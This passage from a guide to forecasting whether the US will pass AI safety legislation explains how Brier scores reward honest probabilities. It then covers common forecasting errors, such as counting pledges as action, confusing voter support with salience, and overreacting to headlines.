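| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The RAND forecasters' 1% earned a score of 0.0001, which is almost perfect.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the average score over many such questions is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero only when q equals p. Reporting 28% while believing 13% would therefore worsen the expected score by 0.0225.

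One question reveals very little about a forecaster's skill. If no law passes, a 5% forecast will score better than a 13% forecast, even if 13% was the better estimate. Forecasters can learn more by also recording the intermediate steps as separate questions. In this example, they would record a 60% chance that the House passes a qualifying bill by the end of 2027 and an 18% chance that both chambers do (60% × 30%). If the House passes a bill easily and the Senate never votes, forecasters will be able to see from the scores which part of the reasoning was wrong. The steps are related, so they are not fully independent tests.

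### Common errors

The most common error is to count a pledge as action. If the companies that signed the White House accord hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, news outlets may report that AI developers now undergo audits, but the answer to this question would still be "no". House Democrats have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review, but this request would not count either.

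Forecasters also confuse how many voters support a policy with how much they care about it. Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. That is a reason to think a yes vote is politically safe, but a much weaker reason to expect a Republican senator to defy Trump. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but only 1–3% chose them when other pollsters asked for a single top issue.

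Executives' speeches usually don't show which government powers their companies would accept, but draft bills do. In October, a month after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace, the company was privately circulating a draft bill on when the government could block a model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), which relays a Politico report, the risk would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The article's claim that this would make intervention nearly impossible is an exaggeration, since the July text of the FRONTIER Act set almost the same threshold.

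Forecasters can also overreact to the latest headline. In May an apparently automated trader on Manifold raised its estimate from 12% to 45% after reports that the White House was studying a system to vet new models before release. The order Trump eventually signed was voluntary. The trader had written down what would change its estimate, including the collapse of the White House plan. Forecasters who do the same before each big story can check the next headline against their list.
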